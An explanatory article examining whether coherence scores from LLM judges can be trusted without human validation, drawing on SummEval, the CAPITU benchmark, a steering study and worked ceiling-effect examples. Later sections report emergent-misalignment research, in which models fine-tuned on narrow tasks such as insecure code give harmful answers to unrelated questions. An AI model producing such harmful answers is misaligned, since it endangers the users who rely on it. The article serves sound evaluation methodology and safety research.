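# Can coherence scores from a language model be trusted without human validation?

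## What is text coherence, and how does a language model score it?

A text is coherent when its sentences connect to each other and form an ordered whole. Teachers mark essays for coherence, and researchers who build systems that write summaries, stories or answers want to measure it in the output. Researchers used to pay people to read and score the texts. Many now use a large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. They give the model each text, prompt it for a score and publish the average. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

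Human validation means comparing the judge's scores with ratings that people gave the same texts under the same definition of coherence. Studies often skip this step. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), for example, scored the Brazilian Portuguese writing of 18 models without it. Whether a reader can trust such scores depends on what coherence is and how the judge produces them.

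### Coherence and its neighbours

Wang, in *CS 4120*, a university course on language processing, sets coherence beside grammar. Grammar separates a well-formed sentence from a random string of words, and coherence does similar work for groups of sentences. An invented example shows how far apart the two can lie:

> Marta bought a bicycle in April. A bicycle has two wheels, and people in Mesopotamia used wheels more than five thousand years ago. However, Mesopotamia lies between two rivers. Therefore the river was cold this morning, and Marta missed her train.

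The text is fluent because each sentence is grammatical and easy to read. Its claims about wheels and rivers are true. It also has plenty of cohesion, the linguists' term for explicit links between sentences. Nouns recur, and "however" and "therefore" appear where a writer would usually put them. But the sentences linked by "however" don't contrast, the ones introduced by "therefore" don't follow from what came before, and the reader never learns what the text is about.

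A text can also be coherent without such links. "The road was icy. Two cars lay in the ditch" has no connective and no repeated noun, but readers infer that the ice caused the cars to slide off the road. Singh (2024), in *Discourse Coherence*, observes that people tend to read coherence into texts that lack it, so a human rating may partly reflect connections the rater added.

Coherence is also separate from factual accuracy and relevance. A paragraph arguing that the Moon is made of ice, that sunlight melts ice and that the Moon must therefore be shrinking is coherent but false. For a summary, relevance means picking out the important content of the source, so a well-ordered paragraph about a side issue can be coherent without being relevant.

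Coherence has two levels, local and global. Hockenmaier's *CS447 Natural Language Processing* defines local coherence as coherence between adjacent sentences. Singh describes it as consecutive thoughts relating to each other, without the text jumping from one person or thing to the next. Global coherence depends on the order of the parts and the conventions of the genre, such as the expected organization of a legal brief or an academic paper. A long report can move smoothly from each sentence to the next and still wander from its question, while a three-sentence summary has little global structure to get wrong. A single coherence score combines the two levels, so nobody can tell from the number alone which one lowered it.

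### From text to score

To score coherence, a program gives the language model a prompt that combines the text with a rubric, the written instructions on what each score means. Rubrics for coherence often give little detail. One of the five templates printed in full in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reads "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)", followed by a request for one number only. It doesn't define coherence or the three middle scores. The prompt in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) adds a definition, that the summary should have a good structure and its sentences should build on one another. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) defines coherence as the quality of all sentences together, "to fit together and sound natural", though sounding natural is close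 to fluency. Models given these three prompts are judging somewhat different qualities, but a paper would report all three results as "coherence".

The model then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. On a five-point scale, the tokens that matter are the digits 1 to 5. Suppose 4 gets 70 percent, 5 gets 25 percent and 3 gets 5 percent. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so it outputs 4 and leaves out the other probabilities. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to keep them. A researcher can read the probabilities directly, which is exact and takes little compute but requires the model to give its score without reasoning first. Or the researcher can let the model write out its reasoning before the score, run it several times and count how often each score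 comes up. This takes more compute but typically yields better judgments.

Next the program extracts the number from the output, which requires some small decisions. When a judge's output contained no usable score, *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) followed earlier practice and gave the text the lowest score on the scale. This records a formatting failure as very poor coherence.

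Finally, the researcher averages the scores for each system that wrote the texts. If one system's four summaries get 5, 4, 4 and 3 and another's all get 4, both systems average 4.0, although the first got both the highest and the lowest score.

The method described so far is pointwise scoring, in which the judge gives a number to one text at a time. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two texts and says which is better or declares a tie. A pairwise judge needs no scale, so nobody has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. But the result doesn't show how coherent either text is, since the better of two muddled texts still wins. Pairwise comparison also requires more judgments. If 16 systems each summarise the same 100 articles, pointwise scoring takes 1,600 judgments, while comparing every pair of systems on every article takes 12,000. The pairwise figure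 doubles if the researcher presents each pair in both orders, a common precaution because many judges favour the text in a particular position.

### SummEval

The 16 systems and 100 articles come from *SummEval*, a dataset that supplies much of the evidence about coherence judges. To build it, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) picked 100 news articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail collection and gathered the summaries that 16 systems had produced. Five crowd workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The experts had all written about summarization, two for academic conferences and one in a senior thesis.

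The instructions define coherence as the collective quality of all the sentences. A good summary has a clear structure, and each sentence builds on the one before to give an orderly account of the topic, not just a collection of related facts. Consistency is factual agreement with the source article, so a summary that repeats the article's mistake is consistent. Fluency concerns individual sentences. Relevance means including the important content and leaving out the rest.

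Three summaries of one story, about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace, show experts keeping these qualities apart and crowd workers blurring them:

| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and complete | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Unclear pronouns, factual errors | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
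| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Accurate, but with repeated words and phrases | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts scored the summaries in two rounds. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After the first round, the experts' alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49. The experts then reviewed the summaries on which their scores differed by more than two points, this time seeing each other's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that agreement therefore came from seeing the other experts' scores, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. The experts still differed most on coherence and relevance.

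*Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, had less success with the same four criteria. It reports that agreement between annotators was about zero in early trials because they struggled to tell the criteria apart. The study kept only coherence and consistency.

The expert averages suggest that coherence is worth measuring separately. Most of the systems scored above 4.7 for fluency, while their coherence scores ranged from 2.28 to 4.18. The reference summaries that come with the news collection averaged 4.79 for fluency but only 3.26 for coherence. Fabbri and colleagues attribute this partly to how the collection was built, since many references are bullet points joined into a paragraph. Copying an article's first three sentences earned 4.16 for coherence, nearly the top score, presumably because a journalist had written them to follow one another. Any finding that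 rests on SummEval calls for caution, because its systems date from 2017 to 2019 and their summaries contain crude errors ("caught on camera camera camera") that current models seldom make.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

A judge that gave every summary a 4 on every run would be perfectly reliable, since reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under equivalent conditions. But its scores would have no validity, which is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality it is meant to measure, because they would not depend on the text.

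A judge that always answers 4 can do passably on a simple count of matches. Bellibatlu and colleagues took 250 SummEval summaries and used the experts' average, rounded to a whole number, as the correct answer. A constant 4 was right 34.8 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 25 real judges they tested, was right 45.2 percent of the time. Exact matching is a harsh test on a five-point scale because a near miss counts as wrong, but ten points is still a small lead over a judge that ignores the text.

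Real judges can show a milder version of the same fault. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested judges on pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, but the share of wins that went to answers in one position was 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split, respectively. Repeating the test would not have exposed this bias, because the preference for a position also repeats.

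Testing validity takes an outside standard, usually human ratings, and a statistic that expresses how well the judge agrees with them. Four are common:

- Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.
- Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of scores, so only the order of the texts counts.
- Kendall correlation looks at every pair of texts and weighs the pairs that judge and humans put in the same order against those they put in opposite orders.
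- Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters choose the same label, beyond what chance would give.

The three correlations range from −1 (opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect). Fabbri and colleagues found a Pearson correlation close to 0 between the average expert score and the average crowd score of each summary, so ratings are not necessarily reliable just because they come from people. Researchers can correlate the scores of individual texts (item level) or the average scores of the systems that wrote them (system level).

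The formula for kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The constant judge shows what the correction does. It uses the label 4 every time, so by chance alone it should match the experts exactly as often as they give a 4, which is 34.8 percent of the time. Both p_o and p_e equal 0.348, and kappa is 0. The correlations have no value at all here, because scores that never vary have no order to compare.

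Correlation and kappa can also give different results for a judge that does respond to the text. If a judge scores every summary one point above the experts, all three correlations equal 1, but none of the scores match. Which statistic matters depends on how the scores will be used. Getting the order right is enough to rank systems, but a claim that a system's texts are "highly coherent" also requires the scores to be at the right level.

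### Why researchers skip the human check

Cost is the most obvious reason to use a language model instead of human raters. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* puts the price of judging all 1,600 SummEval summaries at $3.20 and estimates that human evaluation costs 10 to 20 times as much. That estimate looks low. At the $12 an hour that Fabbri and colleagues aimed to pay their crowd workers, 20 times $3.20 would pay one rater for a little over five hours, or 12 seconds per summary. Careful reading by several experts would cost far more. Maia Polo and colleagues also attribute the scarcity of human labels to the high cost of annotation.

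Scoring with a language model is also fast and easy to scale. Fujinuma describes the appeal as "automatic, scalable, and cost-effective evaluation across diverse tasks". A team comparing 18 models on hundreds of prompts can get every score the same day and rerun the whole evaluation when a new model appears.

Reports that LLM judges agree with people on other tasks can also make a new validation study seem redundant. Bellibatlu and colleagues write that judging by LLM "is cheap, fast, and correlates well enough with human preference" to have replaced human annotation across much of evaluation.

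This reasoning is weak because much of that record concerns which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and scoring coherence on a five-point scale is a different task. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the same 25 judges on both kinds of question. When picking the more relevant of two passages, the best judge was right 90 percent of the time, 40 percentage points better than always giving the same answer. On coherence, the best judge's lead was the ten points already mentioned. Part of the difference comes from choosing among five options instead of two, but a researcher who reports coherence on a five-point scale faces that difficulty too.

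## What do coherence scores near the top of the scale hide?

CAPITU tests whether models follow instructions when they write in Brazilian Portuguese. Each of its 200 single-turn prompts (one question, one answer) requires a short piece about one of eight classic works of Brazilian literature that meets one to four constraints. A typical prompt requests a critical analysis of *Dom Casmurro* in 120 to 150 words, with at most five words ending in "-mente", the Portuguese counterpart of "-ly". A program checks the constraints by counting words and matching patterns.

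A program that checks an answer's word count can't tell whether the text makes sense. Bonás and colleagues point out that a model asked for an 80-word summary could pass by writing "resumo" ("summary") 80 times. They therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score every answer for coherence from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini received the original prompt, the answer and some facts about the book, and returned a score with a one-sentence justification. Its instructions call for "coherence and clarity" but don't define either term or describe what any score means.

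### High marks for all 18 models

The models' average coherence scores range from 91.7% for Sabiazinho-3, a small Brazilian model, to 99.0% for GPT-5. Bonás and colleagues infer from this that the constraints "do not significantly impair response quality". In their limitations section, however, they acknowledge the lack of human validation and add that such high scores for every model suggest that the judge "may lack sufficient discriminative power" and may miss subtle differences in quality.

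The caveat weakens the inference because, if the judge can't detect a moderate loss of coherence, the scores will be high whether or not the constraints caused one. The inference would be weak even with a perfect judge, because it isn't based on a comparison. To find out how constraints affect coherence, a researcher needs the same models' answers to the same tasks without constraints.

CAPITU groups its prompts into three levels of difficulty, with one, two, or three to four constraints, and reports how often each model satisfied every constraint at each level. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, did so on 85.7 percent of the easy prompts and 46.7 percent of the hard ones. The paper doesn't break down coherence scores by difficulty. Doing so would need no new data, although a judge that gives nearly everything top marks might score all three levels about the same.

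Two answers printed in the paper suggest that constraints do sometimes hurt coherence. One prompt asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for a comment on *A Hora da Estrela* in exactly 180 words, with no word used more than five times. The answer drops many articles and reads like a telegram ("Book remains urgent: invites deep reflection", in translation), presumably because articles use up the repetition limit fastest. Another prompt asked the same model for an acrostic on "CÉU" ("sky") in exactly eight lines. The model wrote a heading and seven separate statements about *Macunaíma* that could go in almost any order, and it misspelled "entidade" ("entity") as "Éntidade" to get its É. Bonás and colleagues chose these answers to illustrate broken constraints, so they aren't typical, and the paper doesn't give their coherence scores. But a judge meant to measure how much constraints hurt coherence should rate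 them clearly below an ordinary essay.

The scores seem to carry some information. Among the Qwen models that reason before answering, the 8B, 14B and 32B versions average 92.2, 92.7 and 96.2, as expected if larger models write better. Other results are harder to explain. Sabiá-3 scores 97.0 but its successor, Sabiá-4, scores 96.0, and Claude Haiku 4.5 (98.3) scores higher than GPT-5.2 with reasoning (97.6). Any of these gaps could reflect a real difference in coherence, but the published data give no way to tell which ones do and which are due to chance.

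The averages also don't show how a gap arose. GPT-5 leads GPT-5.2 with reasoning by 1.4 percentage points, or a total of 2.8 points over 200 answers that the judge scored from 0 to 1. Losing a tenth of a point on each of 28 answers would produce that gap, and so would three answers of pure nonsense. CAPITU publishes only averages for coherence, so a reader can't tell which of these very different findings is closer to the truth.

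### What coherence does to the ranking

CAPITU combines the two measurements into a final score:

Final = (2I + C) / 3

Here I is instruction compliance and C is coherence. A one-point difference in coherence moves the final score by a third of a point. Average coherence scores span 7.3 points, enough to move the final score by about 2.4 points. Among the eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they span only 1.4 points, or about 0.5 points of the final score. Instruction compliance ranges from 82.5 to 99.3 and has a weight of two thirds, so it can move the final score by about 11 points. Most of the ranking therefore comes from instruction compliance, which a program can check.

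For that part, Bonás and colleagues also had a person judge 100 of the same cases without seeing the program's verdicts. The person agreed with the program on 92, and the program had been too strict on the other eight.

At the top of the table, though, coherence decides the order:

| Model | Instruction accuracy | Coherence | Formula applied to these averages | Published final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
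| GPT-5 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.0 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 99.3 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 87.7 | 96.2 | 90.5 | 92.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.5 | 98.3 | 87.8 | 89.2 |

GPT-5.2 with reasoning has the highest instruction accuracy of all 18 models but finishes third. Compared with GPT-5, its lead of 0.3 points on instructions raises its final score by 0.2, while its deficit of 1.4 points on coherence lowers it by nearly 0.5. First place in an instruction-following benchmark therefore depends on a small difference between two unvalidated coherence averages, both close to the maximum.

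The last two columns of the table don't match, and the same is true of nearly every model in CAPITU. The largest discrepancy, 2.1 points for Qwen3-235B with reasoning, is almost as big as the effect of coherence. The columns probably differ because the published final score is an average over prompts, while instruction accuracy pools individual instructions. The 70 easy prompts make up 35 percent of the prompts but only about a sixth of the instructions, so a model that does well on easy prompts gets a higher final score than pooling would give it. Qwen3-235B with reasoning fits this explanation, since it satisfied every constraint on 98.6 percent of the easy prompts and 65.0 percent of the hard ones.

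This problem doesn't affect the 2.4 points for coherence, because every prompt has exactly one coherence score. The 11 points for instructions are approximate, and working backwards from the published final scores gives a figure nearer 10.

### Full marks for texts that differ

We can only suspect a ceiling effect in CAPITU, because only average scores are public. A study of steering shows a ceiling effect in individual scores. Steering means altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, so that its answers show more or less of some trait. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) examined whether one part of a steering method, the conceptor, adds anything to the effect of the other parts. A conceptor is a matrix fitted to the activations that a model produces while it displays the trait.

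To test whether the matrix made the text more or less coherent, the researchers generated answers in pairs, one with the full method and one with the matrix removed, using the same question and random seed for both. Three models, four traits, 20 questions and two samples per question gave 480 pairs, or 40 for each of the 12 combinations of model and trait. A judge then scored all 960 answers for coherence from 0 to 100.

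The first rubric contradicted itself. Under it, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was not supposed to consider whether an answer was correct, but could give 100 only to answers with "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". A hallucination is a made-up fact, and hallucinating was one of the four traits in the study. If the matrix led a model to invent more facts, the model's coherence score could fall even if its answers were just as coherent.

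Razdan and Balamurugan noticed the problem and had a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rescore all 960 answers under a new rubric. The new rubric explicitly allows a coherent answer to contain false or fabricated claims. Any answer scores 100 if it is intelligible and its ideas form a clear, connected train of thought.

Without the contradiction, 872 of the 960 answers (90.8 percent) scored exactly 100. Of the 88 lower scores, 75 went to the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In seven of the 12 combinations, all 80 answers scored 100.

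In those seven combinations, the confidence interval for the effect of the matrix has zero width. The study computed its intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws 20 questions at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and averages their score differences. It does this 20,000 times, and the spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on the particular questions. When every difference is 0, every average is also 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, which would look like a perfectly precise finding of no effect.

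The seven saturated combinations contain 280 of the 480 pairs, but only 195 of the 480 consist of identical texts. At least 85 pairs in those combinations therefore differ in wording but still have two scores of 100.

Two answers can differ in wording and be equally clear, and current models of seven or eight billion parameters rarely become incoherent in a short answer, so perhaps most of these pairs really are equally coherent. But the scores would look the same if they weren't. Razdan and Balamurugan rightly attribute the zero-width intervals to a saturated measure rather than to answers of equal quality.

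In five of the 12 combinations, some answers scored below 100. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the fewest perfect scores, 54 out of 80, on the hallucination trait. The estimated effect of the matrix there is 1.9 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 11.6, the widest of the 12. The intervals are narrowest where the judge gave every answer 100, so a reader who takes narrow intervals as a sign of quality would trust the wrong results.

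The results also differed between judges. In six of the seven saturated combinations, the first judge had found small differences, none larger than one point. These may have reflected a real effect or just noise, and the comparison can't show which because the rubric changed along with the judge.

The scores certainly contain some noise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran at temperature 0, but in two of the 195 pairs with identical text it gave the two copies different scores, 10 points apart in one pair and 20 in the other. A 20-point difference in one pair shifts the average for its combination by half a point, and the largest average difference in the rescored data is 2.1 points.

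### How a ceiling shrinks, erases or reverses a gap

The effect of a score ceiling on a comparison depends on which differences the ceiling removes. In an invented example, experts score 100 texts from each of several systems on a five-point scale. An LLM judge gives a 5 to every text that the experts rate 4 or 5, and a 4 to every text that they rate 3.

| System | Experts' scores | Experts' average | Judge's scores | Judge's average |
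|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 fives, 40 fours, 20 threes | 4.20 | 80 fives, 20 fours | 4.80 |
| B | 70 fives, 25 fours, 5 threes | 4.65 | 95 fives, 5 fours | 4.95 |
| C | 40 fives, 60 fours | 4.40 | 100 fives | 5.00 |
| D | 70 fives, 30 fours | 4.70 | 100 fives | 5.00 |
| E | 100 fours | 4.00 | 100 fives | 5.00 |
| F | 90 fives, 10 threes | 4.80 | 90 fives, 10 fours | 4.90 |

The experts scored B 0.45 points higher than A, but the judge's scores differ by only 0.15, with 4.80 for A and 4.95 for B. A reader who saw only the judge's scores would probably call both systems excellent, though the experts gave a middling 3 to 20% of A's texts and only 5% of B's.

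Whether a gap counts as established depends on its size relative to its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if one repeated the comparison with new texts. For two systems with n texts each, the standard error is

SE = √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two sets of scores. The experts' scores for A and B have variances of 0.56 and 0.33, so the standard error is about 0.094 and the gap is about 4.8 standard errors. The judge's scores have variances of 0.16 and 0.05. That makes the standard error about 0.046, and the gap comes to about 3.3 standard errors.

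Crowding at the top of the scale reduces the spread of scores as well as the gap between systems, so the evidence weakens less than the gap does. With 100 texts per system, both the experts' and the judge's scores show a clear difference, since both gaps exceed the usual threshold of about two standard errors. With 30 texts per system in the same proportions, the experts' gap would be 2.6 standard errors and the judge's 1.8, so only the experts' scores would show that B is significantly better. It would take about 210 texts per system scored by the judge to match the strength of the evidence from 100 scored by the experts.

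Systems C and D differ only in how many fours and fives the experts give them, and the judge gives all of those texts a 5. The experts' gap of 0.30, about 4.5 standard errors, is therefore exactly zero in the judge's scores, and it would still be zero with 10,000 texts.

E and F show that a ceiling can also reverse a result. E's texts are all decent but none is excellent, while F's are mostly excellent with a few weak ones. The experts score F 0.80 points higher than E. The judge scores F's excellent texts no higher than E's decent ones but marks down the weak ones, so it scores E 0.10 points higher than F. Although small, that gap is 3.3 standard errors, so the wrong ranking would appear statistically significant.

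Something like this could explain the top of CAPITU's ranking. If GPT-5.2 with reasoning generally wrote better texts than GPT-5 but produced a few poor ones, a judge of this kind would rank it lower for coherence. Nothing published confirms this or rules it out.

A real judge is less consistent than the one in this example. It will sometimes give a 4 to a text that experts rate 5, and its leniency may vary with length or style. A narrow range of scores also tends to lower a judge's correlation with human ratings. But even though the judge in the example makes no random errors and never ranks a worse text above a better one, its scores still hide the difference in one comparison and reverse the result of another.

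For the same reason, finding no difference between two systems doesn't show that there is none. The systems may be equally good, but there might also be too few texts, or the scores might have reached the top of the scale. The standard way to show that two systems are equivalent is to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then show that the confidence interval excludes gaps that large. Saturated scores pass this test too easily. The interval for the difference between C and D runs from 0 to 0, so they count as equivalent even though the experts' scores for them differ by 0.30. A claim of equivalence therefore also needs evidence that the judge would have detected a gap if there were one.

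### When a judge only has to catch gibberish

There is a good answer to these criticisms of CAPITU. Bonás and colleagues added coherence as a "safeguard against degenerate solutions", such as the 80 repetitions of "resumo". For that purpose, the judge needs to tell writing from gibberish, not a good essay from a very good one, and one would hope for nearly perfect averages from 18 capable models.

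LLM judges can probably recognize incoherent text, even if they are useless for comparing good texts. In a broader experiment, Razdan and Balamurugan also tried a form of steering that presumably wrecked the models' output. Even with its contradictory rubric, the first judge gave these answers an average coherence of 0 for all three models and all seven traits tested, while answers from the unsteered models mostly averaged in the 80s and low 90s.

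CAPITU's formula doesn't use the judge as a screen, however. A screen would reject an answer that makes no sense, but the formula gives it 0.67 if it satisfies every constraint. A coherent answer that meets half its constraints gets the same score, and one that meets one of three gets 0.56. The formula also rewards small differences in coherence among answers that any screen would pass, and those differences put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-5.2 with reasoning. If the purpose is to catch gibberish, it would make more sense to set the final score to zero below some coherence cut-off and ignore coherence above it.

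Research on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model further on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, uses a cut-off of this sort. In the usual set-up, an LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it accords with human values) and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the coherence floor "keeps degenerate text from scoring as misaligned". *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the same reason and adds that the floor keeps out refusals. That seems doubtful, since "I can't help with that" is a coherent sentence.

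Nadaf's study also shows that a coherence score near the top of the scale can be useful. He blocked a set of directions in a model's activations throughout training, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. A model that produced only gibberish would also give no misaligned answers, because gibberish fails the coherence test. But average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, which makes that explanation very unlikely. This argument requires only that the judge doesn't give gibberish a 96, so it holds even if the judge can't distinguish 96 from 90.

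A coherence screen matters more when it removes more texts. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and music, then collected 1,200 answers to eight questions. The judge found 918 of them coherent, and 54 of those, or 5.9 percent, were misaligned. The screen discarded the other 282 answers, almost a quarter of the total. If 20 of those were actually coherent and misaligned, the rate would be 74 out of 938, or 7.9 percent. In an experiment like this, mistakes at the bottom of the scale matter a great deal, because a screen that is too strict can make a model look safer than it is.

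With a coherence cut-off of 50, it can also matter whether a score of exactly 50 passes. The rubric that Gupta and colleagues print describes a 50 as an answer that "kind of makes sense but seems a bit confused", with the model rambling, so a judge that follows it will give rambling answers exactly that score. Nadaf keeps answers that score 50, while the more common rule drops them. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of the same choice at the alignment cut-off. For one model, trained on a legal dataset, 26.9 percent of answers were misaligned if a score of exactly 30 didn't count and 42.0 percent if it did. When they replaced the judge's most probable score with an average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities, the rate was 32.7 percent under both rules, because such averages seldom land exactly on a round number.

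Setting the cut-off near the top of the scale brings back the ceiling problems. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the coherence threshold from 50 to 99 in some experiments to keep only clearly coherent answers. In the steering study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 100 to nine answers in ten, so with a judge like that, the stricter threshold could remove at most one answer in ten. It may also remove the wrong answers if the judge follows the rubric that Gupta and colleagues print, which has the same flaw as the first rubric in the steering study because it reserves 100 for answers without hallucinations. A fluent, harmful answer built on an invented fact could score 95 and drop out of the count.

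Other studies use coherence scores both to filter out incoherent text and to measure degrees of coherence. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) discard training examples that score below 0.5 for coherence on a scale of 0 to 1. In one experiment, if this leaves fewer than 20 examples, they take the 20 most coherent, which already requires the judge to rank texts. They also use coherence to compare steering methods. Stronger steering usually brings out more of the trait but makes the text less coherent, so they adjust each method until its answers average 80 out of 100 for coherence and then measure the trait.

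Comparing methods at a coherence of 80 is sensible, but it is fair only if 80 means the same thing for every method. The results are sensitive to the level chosen. On Qwen2.5-7B, one simple method scores 74.8 for the trait at a coherence of 80, but only 34.8 when it has to match the coherence of the same model steered by a written instruction. If the judge were slightly more lenient towards one method's style of error, that method could use stronger steering and look better than it should.

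A judge used only as a screen doesn't need to make fine distinctions, but its users still have to show several things, most basically that it catches the texts it is meant to catch. For CAPITU, this would mean giving the judge answers that satisfy the constraints but have no meaningful content, including the 80 repetitions of "resumo", and reporting how many score below the cut-off. The test should also include less obvious cases, such as an answer that starts well and then repeats itself, or a string of fluent but unconnected sentences, because a judge that catches every repeated word might still pass the story of Marta and her bicycle.

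The screen must also let unusual but sensible writing through. A judge that applies the standards of an essay may rate a bullet list, an acrostic or an answer in an odd persona as disordered. If one system produces more of these than another, the screen will remove more of its answers and bias the comparison. Authors should report how many answers the screen removed from each system, because an average coherence score doesn't show this.

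Conclusions shouldn't depend on the exact coherence cut-off. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, keep the usual threshold of 50 and also rank their models at 30 and 70 to see whether the order holds. They measure the models' general capabilities as well, because a model that training has made less competent can write clearly enough to pass the threshold and still give bad advice out of confusion.

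None of these checks shows whether people would set the cut-off in the same place. In their proposed checklist for misalignment research, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to compare the judge with a subset of answers labelled by humans, and to report its systematic errors along with the rate of agreement. This is a modest amount of work for a screen, because people only have to say whether an answer makes sense, which is much easier than choosing between a 4 and a 5. They can spend most of their time on answers that scored close to the cut-off, and check a smaller sample from further away to catch gross mistakes.

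## Why do language models give so many texts top marks for coherence?

When a language model judge gives nearly every text close to full marks for coherence, the simplest explanation is that the texts are coherent. But the judge may also be lenient, miss moderate faults or reward familiar wording, or the scale may push scores towards the top. Several of these can be true at once, and they call for different responses. If the texts are coherent, changing the judge won't help much, and the researcher needs harder writing tasks or a stricter rubric. If the judge is at fault, harder tasks may only produce worse texts that get the same high scores.

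Much of the evidence comes from judges scoring translations, mathematics or general quality. It shows how judges and scales can behave, but it can't establish what happened in a particular coherence study.

### The texts may deserve high marks

Current models rarely write incoherent short prose. A 120-word comment on a novel leaves little room for ideas to become disconnected, so a judge whose rubric covers only whether the ideas connect will find few faults. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Five LLM judges scored AI agents from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Compliance with policy got the highest scores, and for most judges those scores also varied least. The paper attributes this to the agents seldom breaking the rules.

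Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested whether high scores came from the texts. In their main experiment, four judges scored mostly human-written reference texts, which datasets supply as model answers, in 27 languages. Average scores for question answering and for reference translations were above 4.5 out of 5. The researchers then had three of the judges score translations and summaries that AI systems had produced for AfroBench, a benchmark of African languages:

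| Judge | Mean: references | Mean: system output | Standard deviation: references | Standard deviation: system output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 4.35 | 3.68 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.42 | 3.35 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.31 | 3.32 | 0.72 | 1.18 |

All three judges gave the system output lower and more varied scores. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that their choice of texts had caused the earlier scores to bunch together, and that the judges could distinguish good texts from bad ones.

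This shows that these judges don't give high marks to everything, but it shows little else. The two sets contain different texts, and the comparison includes no human ratings to show how far apart they were in quality. A judge that detects a garbled translation could still miss the difference between a good paragraph and a very good one. The scores also measure overall quality rather than coherence alone. Reference texts don't always deserve high coherence scores either, since the experts in SummEval gave the reference summaries an average of only 3.26.

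*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids one of these problems by having every system answer the same questions. GPT-5-mini scored eight models' answers to 500 difficult prompts from 0 to 5. After conversion to a 100-point scale, GPT-5-mini's own answers averaged 96.4 and those of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B averaged 42.3. The same judge and scale can therefore produce near-perfect scores for one model and much lower scores for another.

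### The judge may be lenient or blunt

A judge is lenient if it gives higher scores than people would, and blunt if it fails to separate better texts from worse ones. A judge that is lenient with good texts also becomes blunt, because scores can't rise past the top of the scale.

In the customer support study, one judge, Gemma-4-31B, was more lenient than the other four, giving higher average scores on all five qualities. Differences between texts can't explain this, because all five judges scored the same ones. However, comparing judges can't reveal leniency they all share. If all five were too lenient about policy compliance, the results would look just like those for agents that rarely break rules.

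Stronger evidence comes from texts whose quality is already known. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected research-level mathematics problems, each with one expert solution and nine solutions written by language models, of which four were correct and five were wrong. Four LLM judges scored the solutions from 1 to 10 under the same rubric, which reserved 10 for a completely correct and rigorous solution.

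Histograms of the scores show that two judges from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, used most of the scale, while two Qwen3 judges clustered their scores near 10, especially the larger one, Qwen3-235B. Half the solutions were wrong, so this many high scores can't be deserved. Missing instructions can't be the cause either, because the rubric describes what the scores mean.

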